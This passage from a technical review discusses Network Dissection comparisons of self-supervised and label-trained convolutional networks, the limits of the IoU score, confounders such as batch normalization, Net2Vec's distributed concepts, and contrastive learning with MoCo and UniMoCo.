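Owens and colleagues could count units by hand in only a few networks. Network Dissection needs no raters. Bau and colleagues used it in 2017 to compare ten self-supervised networks, including the sound network, and Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve.

### The networks

Both papers compare the self-supervised networks with four AlexNets trained on labels, one each for ImageNet, Places205, Places365, and ImageNet and Places365 combined (the Hybrid network). Places365 has more scene categories than Places205 but fewer photographs (1.6 million). An AlexNet with random weights served as a baseline, since any detectors in it can't come from training.

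All of these networks were tested at conv5 with the same images, concepts and cut-off. Their architectures differed little, except for that of transinv, which the extended version added along with the inpainting network. Transinv had an advantage over the others because it is based on VGG, and among label-trained networks VGGs have more unique detectors than AlexNets.

Chance differences between training runs probably have little effect on the detector counts. Bau and colleagues trained the Places205 network three more times from different random weights, and the numbers of detectors and unique detectors were similar each time. These repeats covered only supervised training.

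### Object detectors in the label-trained networks

On their project page, Bau and colleagues rank Places365 first for unique detectors, then Places205, then ImageNet. So scene labels led to more detectors than object labels did. Their explanation is that a scene contains several objects, and a network trained to recognise scenes may benefit from detecting them.

In the slides of their conference talk, Bau and colleagues counted 81 object detectors among the Places365 network's 256 units, covering 40 different objects. Zhou, Bau and Torralba confirm these numbers in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* and give 49 object detectors, covering 21 objects, for the ImageNet network. The most common object detectors were for dogs in the ImageNet network and for water in the Places network. In the doctoral thesis *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*,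 Zhou (2018) attributes the dog detectors to the label set, in which more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are kinds of dog.

The Places205 network had 51 object detectors on MIT CSAIL's list, 30 fewer than the Places365 network and two more than the ImageNet network. Switching between the two sets of scene labels therefore changed the count about as much as switching from ImageNet's object labels to Places365's scene labels. A gap of 30 object detectors does not prove that two networks learned in fundamentally different ways.

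### Detectors in the self-supervised networks

The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The number of unique detectors varied widely among them, but according to the project page by Bau and colleagues, none had nearly as many as the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. Network Dissection concludes that training on a self-supervised task is much less effective at producing interpretable concepts than training on a large labelled dataset.

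Both papers give the totals as bars without printed numbers. The bars appear to run from the most unique detectors to the fewest, within the label-trained group and then within the self-supervised one. On that reading, the order of the ten self-supervised networks is:

1. tracking
2. object-centric alignment
3. sound
4. learning by moving
5. colouring
6. jigsaw puzzles
7. cross-channel prediction
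8. egomotion
9. context prediction
10. video frame order

The random network comes after all ten. A chart in Zhou's thesis covers all twelve and places transinv between object-centric alignment and sound, so its deeper architecture did not raise it to the level of a label-trained AlexNet. Inpainting comes last, after the random network. If the order follows the counts, learning to fill in holes left conv5 with fewer unique detectors than no training.

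The sound network had more object-selective units than the tracking network in the hand counts, but Network Dissection ranks the tracking network first. The two results are compatible because Network Dissection also counts units selective for textures and colours.

The number of unique detectors also depends on how many concepts of each type Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues list 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. If all 256 units in a layer detected textures, the layer could have at most 47 unique detectors. A network with mostly texture units is therefore at a disadvantage on this measure, however cleanly its units respond. But this limit can't explain why these networks had so few object detectors.

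The texture labels are also less reliable than the object labels. When human raters checked the method's labels for the Places205 network, they accepted 75% of those for object units in conv5 but only 39% of those for texture units. The 39% is a rough figure because there were only 23 texture units. The raters accepted 96% of the descriptions that other people had written for the same texture units, so the units did respond to something recognisable. No raters checked the self-supervised networks, where texture labels matter most. Some of the texture detectors in those networks may respond to something a person would describe differently, such as windows.

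### Results for four tasks

For four of the networks, Bau and colleagues show the highest-scoring concept in each of the network's three leading categories. The numbers are IoU scores, and a dash means that the category was not among the leading three.

| Training | Texture | Object | Part | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | chequered, 0.102 | car, 0.063 | head, 0.061 | – |
| Jigsaw puzzles | perforated, 0.085 | sky, 0.069 | head, 0.091 | – |
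| Colouring | dotted, 0.140 | sky, 0.048 | head, 0.056 | – |
| Tracking | chequered, 0.167 | grass, 0.120 | – | red, 0.100 |

The sound network is the only one of the four whose best object detector responds to a thing with a definite shape. Broden also classes sky and grass as objects, so even the few "object detectors" in the other networks may respond to surfaces. This agrees with the hand count of the tracking network.

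The object scores are also fairly low. The car unit in the sound network reached 0.063, while a car unit and a road unit in the Places365 network reached 0.13 and 0.15. The texture units compare much better, and the tracking network's "chequered" unit scored higher than all three of these object units.

Some units scored just below the cut-off of 0.04 and were not counted. In their slides for *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues include two of these under the heading of interpretable units, a tree unit from the colouring network with a score of 0.039 and a creek unit from the sound network with 0.031. The totals therefore leave out some weak object and scene units in networks trained without labels, as they also do for networks trained with labels.

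MIT News reported that a large majority of the colouring network's units detected textures, and that the tracking network had a higher percentage of scene detectors than a network trained to recognise scenes. The second result is less surprising given that scene-trained networks have few scene detectors in conv5, fewer than a dozen on the Places205 list. Most of their detectors are for the objects and textures that make up a scene.

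### The task-requirement hypothesis

Bau and colleagues hypothesise that different tasks produce different units because units "represent concepts required to solve the primary task", meaning the task the network trained on. A network that predicts sound may need to recognise people and cars, because they make sounds. A network that solves puzzles has to align the parts of objects and scenes. The researchers suggest that recognising textures might be enough for colouring and tracking.

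These explanations are plausible, but Bau and colleagues proposed them after finding the units. The hypothesis predicts nothing if any unit can count as useful for any task. Head detectors turned up in the sound, puzzle and colouring networks, and it is easy to think of a use for them in each, because heads talk, their features have a fixed arrangement, and skin has a limited range of colours. The highest-scoring concept in the sound network's list is "chequered", which has no characteristic sound, but someone could find a use for detecting it too.

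Noroozi and Favaro's 2016 argument implies that training on tracking should produce units for textures, and training on puzzles should produce units for parts. Because the argument predates the comparison, results that match it are better evidence than an explanation made afterwards. The results do match. The tracking network's leading units are for a chequered texture, grass and red, and the puzzle network's highest-scoring unit is for a head. However, this test uses only a handful of units from each network, and the two networks were trained on different images.

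To see how units change when a network's task changes, Zhou and colleagues took the AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels and continued its training on Places365, then did the reverse with the Places365 network. After the switch from ImageNet to Places365, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as pasture and corral. In the other direction, several units became dog detectors.

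About half the units kept their concepts, 139 of 256 in the move to scenes and 135 in the move to objects. Most of the others switched to concepts that visually resembled their old ones in some way. Of the 117 that switched in the move to scenes, 47 had a new concept with a similar shape, 31 one with a similar texture and 18 one with similar colours. A unit's final concept therefore depends on its starting point as well as on the new task. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it can't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the new photographs that came with them. The texton experiment by Owens and colleagues is clearer evidence on this point because it kept the same videos and changed only the target.

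If units represent the concepts a task requires, widening a layer should stop adding new detectors once those concepts are covered. Bau and colleagues widened conv5 of a Places365 AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and replaced the upper layers with a simple average of each unit's map. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, brought no significant increase. This could mean that scene classification doesn't require more concepts, as the hypothesis would suggest, or that AlexNet cannot separate any more. Bau and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

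A unit can also match a concept without contributing to the task. The group's later paper *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020) presents evidence that object classes learned by a scene network play crucial roles in its classifications. This strengthens the hypothesis for networks trained on scene labels. The other network it studied generates images of scenes, so the paper has no matching result for the sound network's car units or the puzzle network's head units.

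### Colour detectors in the colouring network

Bau and colleagues argue that the form of self-supervision matters, citing the colouring network, which trained on colourless images and has almost no colour detectors. This example is weak evidence, because the colourless input alone could explain the lack of colour detectors.

If two photographs differ in hue but have the same lightness everywhere, every unit in the colouring network responds identically to both. So no unit can detect hue directly, whatever task the network is trained on. An AlexNet trained on grey photographs with ImageNet labels would have the same limitation. Counting its colour detectors would be a simple control, but neither paper includes one.

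This task also requires the network to predict colour, and a unit could represent a predicted colour without receiving any colour as input. For example, a unit that responds wherever the texture looks like grass or leaves would have a mask that overlaps many of the regions Broden labels "green". Taken literally, the hypothesis predicts such units, so their near absence counts slightly against it. Defenders could reply that these units would form only in later layers, closer to the output. They could also say that the network needs to recognise the things that have colours, and that a texture unit already does this.

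Network Dissection is also poorly suited to finding colour units. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average, while a unit's mask covers about 0.5%. Even if the whole mask lay on a colour of average frequency, the IoU would be only 0.5/9.1 = 0.055. To pass the cut-off, a unit would need about three quarters of its mask to lie on that colour. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't have a detector. Rarer colours are easier to detect, which may be why red appears in the results more than once.

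Zhou and colleagues found that when they enlarged the masks by lowering the activation threshold, the method matched more units to general concepts such as colours and textures. One unit selective for horses and another selective for paintings were both relabelled as detectors for brown. The researchers deliberately used small masks, which favour specific concepts over general ones.

The label-trained Places205 network receives full colour, yet red was the only colour on its list of conv5 detectors. Having almost no colour detectors in conv5 is therefore not unusual, and we can infer little from it about the colouring task. The contrast with the tracking network, where red is among the leading concepts, is somewhat more informative, but the colouring and tracking networks differ in both input and task.

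The divided cross-channel network would be a better test because both halves trained on the same photographs. If colour detectors appeared only in the half that receives colour, the input would be the likely explanation. Neither paper discusses this comparison.

### Captions as supervision

In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues also tried supervision from captions written by people, which have no fixed list of classes. They used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. The image network was a ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and it started from random weights. Its features went into a second network, an LSTM, which produced a caption one word at a time. The image network learned only through the errors in the LSTM's captions.

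Many object detectors emerged in the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that captions contain high-level information about what is in an image. This fits the task-requirement hypothesis well, because a caption usually names the main objects and a network can't write a good one without recognising them. Unlike an ImageNet label, a caption can mention several objects in one photograph, which may lead to units that detect each of them.

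The experiment shows that object detectors don't depend on class labels. But people wrote the captions, so it doesn't show that the detectors can arise without human supervision, for which the sound network is better evidence.

It is also unclear how much the captions contributed, because ResNet-18 is deeper than AlexNet, and depth generally increases the number of detectors in label-trained networks. The images may have helped too, since COCO's photographs show common objects in their usual surroundings. Zhou and colleagues did not train the same ResNet-18 on the same photographs with a pretext task such as colouring, which would have isolated the effect of the captions, so their result can't be compared directly with those of the twelve self-supervised networks.

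### Object detectors and transfer accuracy

Bau and colleagues also asked whether networks with more object detectors are more useful for new tasks. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last convolutional layer to recognise human actions in photographs from the action40 dataset. They plotted accuracy against the number of unique object detectors and found a positive correlation, although they give no coefficient. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on two scene datasets, indoor67 and sun397, and one object dataset, caltech256.

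In every plot, the label-trained and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, with the label-trained networks having more object detectors and higher accuracy. This gap would produce a positive correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each cluster, so the overall trend may show little more than that label training improves both. Architecture is another confounder, because the label-trained cluster includes deeper networks such as VGG and ResNet, while nearly all the self-supervised networks are AlexNets.

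Bau and colleagues suggest that tasks which encourage more concept detectors may also make a network's features better at telling images apart. Their rotation experiment had already shown that accuracy does not depend on having detectors, but a task could still improve both by making a network learn more about objects.

Among the label-trained networks, accuracy also depends on how well the training data match the test data. The most accurate network on action40 was a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. According to Zhou and colleagues, it had detectors for 75 different objects, while the same design trained on Places had 84. In the extended paper, networks trained on Places did better on the scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet did better on the object dataset. Bau and colleagues infer that accuracy depends on which concepts a network has, as well as how many.

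Among the self-supervised networks, the number of unique detectors poorly predicts how well a network does at object detection on PASCAL VOC. Learning by moving ranks fourth of ten in the chart of unique detectors, but it was barely better than random weights at detection. The puzzle network, which had the best detection score of the group, ranks sixth, and context prediction, which had the second best, ranks ninth. These comparisons count all types of detector and use scores from fine-tuned networks, so they don't contradict the plots, which count object detectors and use frozen layers. Context prediction's low rank is understandable because many of its units respond to image positions, for which Broden has no concepts.

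## Doubts about the 2017 gap: unequal training conditions and distributed concepts

Bau and colleagues attributed the gap in detectors to the training task. But their self-supervised networks came from other groups, and each group had chosen its own images, cropping method and version of AlexNet. Any of these choices could affect how many units match a concept.

### Images, inputs and architecture

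Bau and colleagues describe the self-supervised networks only as AlexNets or networks derived from AlexNet. The groups that built them give more detail:

| Training | Images | Input to the network | A change to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ImageNet | Photographs | None |
| Colouring | ImageNet | Grey photographs | One input channel instead of three |
| Cross-channel prediction | ImageNet | Lightness in one half, colour in the other | Two halves that do not communicate |
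| Jigsaw puzzles | ImageNet | Nine tiles, 64 pixels wide | Finer first layer during training |
| Context prediction | ImageNet | Two patches, 96 pixels wide | Batch normalization |
| Sound | Flickr videos | Video frames | Batch normalization |
| Tracking | YouTube videos | Patches | Smaller upper layer |
| Learning by moving | Frames from a moving vehicle | Small crops | No pooling after conv5 |

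Differences in training images can't explain the whole gap. The colouring, cross-channel, puzzle, context and inpainting networks all trained on ImageNet photographs, and all had fewer unique detectors than the network trained on ImageNet with labels. For the video networks, the images remain a possible cause, because a network trained only on footage from a moving car has had little chance to learn about beds or lamps, whatever its task.

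Training on patches may matter more. In a standard AlexNet, each position in conv5 depends on a window 163 pixels wide, but the context network was trained on patches only 96 pixels wide. The puzzle network's finer first layer shrinks the window to 87 pixels, which is still wider than its tiles. Network Dissection tested both networks on whole images. Training on fragments does little to encourage units for whole cars or beds, though it may still produce units for parts, and the puzzle network's highest-scoring unit was for heads.

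The colouring network did not train on patches, but it had no colour input, which can lower accuracy even when a network trains with labels. An AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs reached 56.5% accuracy with colour images and 50.5% with grey ones.

Training time is a less likely explanation, at least for the sound network. Owens and colleagues trained it for 320,000 rounds of 256 images, slightly longer than the 300,000 rounds of the Places205 baseline. Networks with many texture units also don't look like label-trained networks that stopped training too early. In the Places205 network, object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 rounds, and Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units detected textures before objects.

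For each of these differences, at least one self-supervised network was free of it and still had fewer detectors. But no self-supervised network was free of all of them, and their effects could add up.

### Batch normalization and dropout

Many networks apply batch normalization after each layer during training. For each unit, it subtracts the average activation over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps all units within a similar range. It then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalization makes training faster and more stable.

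Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of their Places205 AlexNet. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. The images, the labels and the rest of the architecture were the same, so a technical choice unrelated to the objective can remove many detectors.

Network Dissection explains the lower interpretability under batch normalization by suggesting that it "whitens" the activations, or evens out their scales, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. A random rotation of conv5 removed 80% of the unique detectors, so even a partial rotation could do damage. The paper did not test this intuition. Rescaling alone can't be responsible, because the method sets a separate threshold for each unit, and multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number leaves its mask unchanged. Batch normalization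 must therefore have changed what the units learned.

At least two of the self-supervised networks used batch normalization. Owens and colleagues used it in the sound network. Doersch and colleagues needed it for context prediction because their network otherwise got stuck giving all eight positions the same probability, though they left out the learned scale and shift. The label-trained AlexNets used for comparison had no batch normalization, so the comparison probably understates how many detectors sound or context prediction can produce. The Places205 variant with batch normalization would have been a fairer comparison for the sound network, but the 2017 papers do not compare the two.

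It is unclear how much of the gap batch normalization explains. The sound network used it and still ranked third among the ten self-supervised networks, while the puzzle network trained without it and ranked sixth. ResNets use batch normalization throughout but had the most unique detectors of any label-trained design. They are also much deeper and have more units in their last layer, which may outweigh the effect of batch normalization.

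Dropout is another such choice. It switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from the upper layers of the Places205 network, more texture detectors and fewer object detectors appeared in conv5, and accuracy fell only to 49.2%. They found the same kind of shift between label-trained and self-supervised networks, but here the labels had not changed. They do not report which of the self-supervised networks used dropout.

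### What the IoU score can detect

The score has limits that depend on the size of a concept. Let m be the share of all pixels that a unit's mask covers, about 0.005, and let c be the share that the concept covers. If the concept is larger than the mask, the best possible case is a mask that lies entirely on the concept. The overlap is then m and the union is c, so

IoU ≤ m / c = 0.005 / c

The IoU can exceed 0.04 only if c is less than 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, so the 12.5% limit on colour detectors also applies to other kinds of concept.

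Real masks are never this clean. If only a share p of the mask lies on the concept, the overlap is pm and the union is m + c − pm. Requiring an IoU above 0.04 and solving for c gives c < m(26p − 1), which lowers the limit quickly:

| Share of the mask on the concept | Largest concept that can have a detector |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% of pixels |
| 75% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 2.8% |

Concept size also has a lower limit. If the concept is smaller than the mask, the best possible IoU is c/m, so c has to exceed 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002, which is the area of about 13 full images in a collection of 63,305. Broden accepts concepts with as few as ten images, so some concepts could never have a detector.

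These limits apply to every network, but their effect depends on the test images. ADE, a collection of annotated scene photographs, supplied all of Broden's scene concepts and many of its objects and parts. Things that are common in rooms and streets therefore cover enough pixels to have detectors, while things that are common in home videos may not. This favours the Places networks over the sound network, whose hand count had already fallen when the test images changed. It explains less well why the network trained on ImageNet labels led, since that network had not trained on scenes either.

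Both limits are approximate, because the sums leave out images with no label from the concept's category. This makes a large difference for textures. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 of its images have texture labels. A unit that responds mainly to these images can cover nearly 5% of their pixels instead of 0.5%, and the method doesn't count the pixels it marks in the rest of Broden.

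High scores are therefore easier to reach for textures than for objects, and the method labels each unit only by its highest score. A unit that responds to windows in street scenes may also respond to chequered close-ups and be labelled a texture detector, which would explain why human annotators disagreed with the method about one such unit. The effect should be greatest in networks whose object scores are already low.

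### Why hand counts and IoU can disagree

Textures only partly explain why the hand counts and Network Dissection rank the sound and tracking networks differently. The two methods also measure different parts of a unit's behaviour.

In the hand counts, raters looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, which is 0.03% of the 200,000 images tested. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of activations at all positions. Even if a unit's mask filled every image it appeared in, it would cover more than 300 images, and in practice it is spread over many more. If a unit's strongest responses are all to babies but its moderately strong ones are to dogs, pillows and faces, raters would call it a baby unit, even though its IoU for babies could be far below 0.04.

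A unit can also pass the IoU test but fail with human raters. Up to four fifths of its mask can cover other things under the IoU test, whereas raters required at least 60% of the images to show the same object.

When Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of conv5, one of the resulting combinations of units looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head unit. Top images can make a unit look more selective than it is, which is a reason to trust the IoU more on selectivity. But a unit's IoU also falls when its mask leaves out part of the object, so a unit that responds reliably and only to car wheels may score poorly for "car".

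### The choice of conv5

Conv5 may be the wrong layer for comparing these networks, since the puzzle and context networks did better at earlier layers when a simple classifier sorted ImageNet photographs. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (Jenni and Favaro, 2018) reports the percentage of correct answers at each layer for the same kind of test on the scene categories of Places.

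| Training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places labels | 40.2 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet labels | 38.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Spotting artifacts | 36.9 | 37.3 | 34.4 |
| Cross-channel prediction | 34.0 | 34.1 | 32.5 |
| Context prediction | 31.9 | 32.7 | 30.9 |
| Sound | 32.1 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Colouring | 29.6 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 35.0 | 34.2 | 29.3 |
| Tracking | 29.9 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
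| Inpainting | 23.4 | 21.9 | 18.4 |
| None (random weights) | 19.8 | 19.1 | 17.5 |

In Jenni and Favaro's pretext task, "spotting artifacts", a network learns to tell real photographs from ones with computer-made flaws. The task came too late to be included in the 2017 comparison.

Every self-supervised network in the table did better at conv3 or conv4 than at conv5. The context network, for example, fell from 32.7% at conv4 to 30.9% at conv5. The last layers of these networks seem to specialise in the pretext task, which has little to do with scenes. Only the network trained on Places labels, which the test also used, peaked at conv5.

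Comparing the networks at conv5 therefore puts most of the self-supervised ones at a disadvantage, but probably not one large enough to explain the gap. Even at their best layers, they remained behind both label-trained networks. A higher score in conv4 also doesn't mean that conv4 has more detectors, because a linear classifier uses all the units of a layer together.

Examining the layer below could even make the texture bias worse. In the Places205 network, human raters identified 114 object units among the 256 in conv5 (45%) and 127 among the 384 in conv4 (33%). Conv5 had 23 texture units and conv4 had 72. The 2017 papers dissected every layer of several label-trained networks, but only conv5 of the self-supervised ones.

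### Net2Vec

A more basic doubt than these is whether single units that match a concept are the right thing to count. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so a network that represented most of these concepts would have to use combinations of units.

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single unit with a trained weighted combination of all the units in the layer in *Net2Vec*. They tested both on outlining the concept in an image (segmentation) and on deciding whether an image contains it (classification).

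For segmentation, they first applied Network Dissection's threshold, so that each unit is either on or off at each position. The combination marks a pixel as part of the concept if

Σ wₖ · aₖ > 0

where aₖ is 1 if unit k is on at that pixel and 0 if it is off, and wₖ is the weight of unit k for this concept. Suppose that, for "dog", a fur unit has a weight of 1 and a grass unit has a weight of −1.5. A pixel where only the fur unit is on counts as dog, while a pixel where both are on does not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on annotated images, and a separate set of images provides the final score. Using a single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

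For classification, they averaged each unit's activation over the image and trained weights on those averages. To find out how many units a concept needs, they kept only the units with the largest weights and trained again.

The tests mainly used an AlexNet trained with ImageNet labels. On average, combinations did better than single units in both tasks and in every layer. For some colours the improvement was up to fourfold. In conv5, classification stopped improving at about 15 units for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. Segmentation peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

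The best single units were also unreliable. The best unit for dogs scored zero on many images of dogs, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. Many units responded to several concepts. One in conv5, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

In conv5, however, the best single unit outlined about a quarter of the concepts better than the weighted combination of units did. A single unit is a special case of a combination, so these failures must come from how the weights were trained. Fong and Vedaldi traced them to concepts with few examples or very small objects.

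Single units can still be meaningful despite these results. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with higher IoU scores tended to have larger positive weights in the combination. The network seems to spread a concept over many units, with the ones that Network Dissection would pick out contributing more.

A concept's list of weights can also serve as its position in a space of concepts, hence the name Net2Vec. These positions show relations between concepts that single-unit labels can't. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" with segmentation weights, and "muzzle" and "paw" with classification weights. Adding the weights for "blue" to those for "grass" and subtracting those for "green" gave a point closest to "sky".

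### Distributed concepts in self-supervised networks

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on conv5 of five self-supervised networks: tracking, sound, object-centric alignment, learning by moving and egomotion. Combining units improved results by a factor of five to six for these networks and two to four for label-trained ones. They conclude that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way.

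If that is right, the 2017 gap partly reflects where networks encode information about objects, and counting detectors exaggerates how much less the self-supervised networks learned. A fivefold improvement would be hard to explain if the self-supervised networks held no information about these concepts outside their best units. But the ratio is a poor measure of how distributed a code is, because it also rises when the single-unit score is low for any other reason.

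Suppose the best single units in a label-trained network have an average IoU of 0.10 and combinations of units reach 0.30, while the figures for a self-supervised network are 0.03 and 0.165. Combining units improves IoU threefold in the label-trained network and 5.5-fold in the self-supervised one. But the absolute gain is larger in the label-trained network (0.20 against 0.135), and the self-supervised network still holds less usable information about the concepts. These numbers are invented, but we already know that self-supervised networks had few good object units, so their ratios are calculated from a low base.

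The choice of concepts lowers that base further. The large ratios must come from segmentation, because Fong and Vedaldi measured classification on balanced sets of images, where guessing gives 50% and accuracy can at most double. The segmentation test leaves out textures and scenes, which have no pixel-level annotations. Single units in self-supervised networks matched textures best, so the test excludes the concepts on which those units would have scored highest.

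Some of the improvement from combining units comes from covering more area, which doesn't require a concept to be spread over units that each mean something else. One unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all positions, but a combination can join many masks. Colours cover 9.1% of the pixels on average, so even perfect colour units would need about 18 masks to cover an average colour. This may be why colours needed so many more units than objects did.

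The five self-supervised networks learned from video or camera movement, so their training images differed from those of the label-trained networks. The sound network also had batch normalization, which might spread concepts over more units. The comparison did not include a network with random weights, which would have shown how much improvement comes just from fitting 256 weights to annotated images.

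Net2Vec makes it likely that single-unit counts miss more in self-supervised networks than in label-trained ones, but it doesn't establish how much more. The level that combinations of units reach is more useful for that than the ratio. If both kinds of network reached the same level, they would differ in how they arrange the information. If the self-supervised networks reached a lower level, they would contain less information that a weighted sum of units could recover.

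### Low scores and missing causal tests

Freiesleben (2023) makes a broader criticism in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubting that units represent concepts even in label-trained networks. On this account, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it disrupts the network's use of the concept.

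Freiesleben argues that Network Dissection gives weak evidence for the activity condition. Bau and colleagues did not explain their IoU cut-off of 0.04, which is very low, and even the best units they show reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the design with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass, and up to 37 of them share the concept "airplane".

The complaint about the cut-off is fair, but the scores are not as bad as they look. A small mask keeps the IoU low even when the whole mask lies on the concept, so an IoU of 0.30 does not mean that a unit is right 30% of the time.

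Bau and colleagues reported that the order of the networks was stable across IoU cut-offs, so the gap between networks doesn't depend on whether 0.04 is a sensible standard for calling a unit a detector. The 2017 papers do not report whether the order would also hold at a different activation threshold.

The stable order also does not help meet the causal condition. Freiesleben cites follow-up work in which removing units had little effect on overall accuracy and reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. From this, Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's recognition of airplanes.

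That inference is doubtful. If 37 units do the same job, removing one should have little effect because the other 36 remain, but removing all 37 could do much more harm. Only an experiment that removes them together can settle this. The general point still holds, though, and it applies more strongly to the self-supervised networks, for which the 2017 papers contain no causal evidence.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

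To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to train all the networks themselves, on the same photographs and for the same number of rounds. The networks would need the same architecture, including the use of batch normalization and dropout. Researchers would also have to train several networks under each objective from different random starting weights, since the 2017 repeats covered only supervised training.

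Some differences are part of the pretext task and can't be removed. A network learning to colour photographs needs greyscale input, for example, and one learning to solve puzzles needs tiles. But the label-trained network can be given the same restriction. The team behind the puzzle task had already shown that this is practical by training their nine-tile network on ImageNet labels. It reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary AlexNet. Dissecting that network alongside the one trained on puzzles would have compared two objectives with nearly the same architecture, similar tiles and the same photographs.

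Each network should be dissected at every layer, using test images that don't favour any one network's training data, and human raters should check the unit labels for both kinds of network. Reporting scores for both single units and combinations of units, with a random network as a baseline, would help distinguish information a network lacks from information it spreads across units. Removing the units that match concepts and measuring the loss on each network's own task would show whether the network was using them.

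## Contrastive learning and the renewed comparison, 2020 to 2025

Around 2020, contrastive learning replaced colouring, puzzles and the other early pretext tasks. A contrastive network learns to recognise when two altered images come from the same photograph. It can take ordinary colour photographs as input and use the same architecture as a label-trained network, which removes several of the differences that complicated the 2017 comparison. Researchers can also add labels to contrastive training without changing the kind of loss (the measure of error that training reduces). In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) trained networks this way on the same photographs with varying shares of labels, then ran Network Dissection on the networks.

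### The MoCo loss

Dai and colleagues built on MoCo, short for Momentum Contrast. For each photograph, a round of MoCo training works as follows:

1. A program makes two altered copies, or views, for example by cropping the photograph at random and changing its colours.
2. The network turns one view into a list of numbers, the query q. A second, slowly changing copy of the network turns the other view into the positive key, k⁺.
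3. The program compares the query with the positive key and with a queue of 65,536 negative keys, which come from other photographs in recent batches.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the query more like the positive key and less like the negative ones. The second copy's weights then move a small step towards the network's own.
5. The new key joins the queue and the oldest one drops out.

The loss for one query is

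L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σ exp(q·k/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the positive key and all the negative ones. The program scales every query and key to length 1, so the product q·k is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies the differences between products.

Suppose τ is 0.2, the query's product with the positive key is 0.8, and there are only three negative keys, with products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The fraction is then 54.6/60.0 = 0.91 and the loss is 0.09. If the product with the positive key were 0.3, the fraction would fall to 0.46 and the loss would rise to 0.79. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive key, so MoCo is in effect a classification task in which every photograph is its own class.

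The alterations keep the network from matching the two views by their exact colours or pixels. One view may show a dog's head and the other its back in a different tint, so the network needs features that both views share. The second copy of the network changes slowly so that keys from different rounds remain comparable.

### Accuracy close to that of label training

The older tasks became less common because contrastive features were much better. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, a neuroscience paper that compared several kinds of training, calls contrastive objectives "much more powerful" than earlier self-supervised ones. According to Dai and colleagues, a simple classifier on the frozen features of a ResNet-50 reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet with the original MoCo and 71.1% with MoCo v2, an improved version from 2020. The same design trained on labels reached 76.5%.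 MoCo v2 reached 93% of the label-trained network's accuracy, while the best layer of the 2016 puzzle network had reached 69% of a label-trained AlexNet's.

MoCo v2 scored 82.5 on PASCAL VOC detection after fine-tuning, compared with 81.3 for the network trained with labels. Efros had bet on this kind of result, but it came about five years after his deadline.

It isn't obvious why such a network should group photographs by class. The loss treats every other photograph as a negative, so it pushes two beagles apart just as it does a beagle and a bus. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a close variant of this loss with a supervised version that leaves photographs of the same class out of the negatives. They proved that with C classes of equal size the two losses differ by at most

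log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

which is 0.60 for 10 classes but only 0.007 for 1,000. With many classes, photographs of the same class make up such a small share of the negatives that pushing them apart hardly affects the total.

This is only a partial explanation. The bound holds for any division of the photographs into 1,000 equal groups, including a random one, so it doesn't explain why the groups that form are beagles and buses. That must depend on the photographs, the alterations and the architecture. The proof also concerns the network's output as a whole, and the loss stays the same if all the output vectors rotate together, so neither particularly favors aligning a class with a single unit.

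### UniMoCo's networks and detectors

Dai and colleagues trained five ResNet-50s on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of them. Each contrastive network trained for 800 epochs (passes through the photographs). Their method, UniMoCo, keeps a queue of labels alongside the queue of keys, and any key with the same label as the query counts as an extra positive. With all the labels, a query has about 66 such positives in the queue. With 10% of them, a labelled query has about 7, and an unlabelled query has only its own second view as a positive.

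MoCo's loss allows for one positive, so Dai and colleagues generalised it to

L = log(1 + Σ Σ exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

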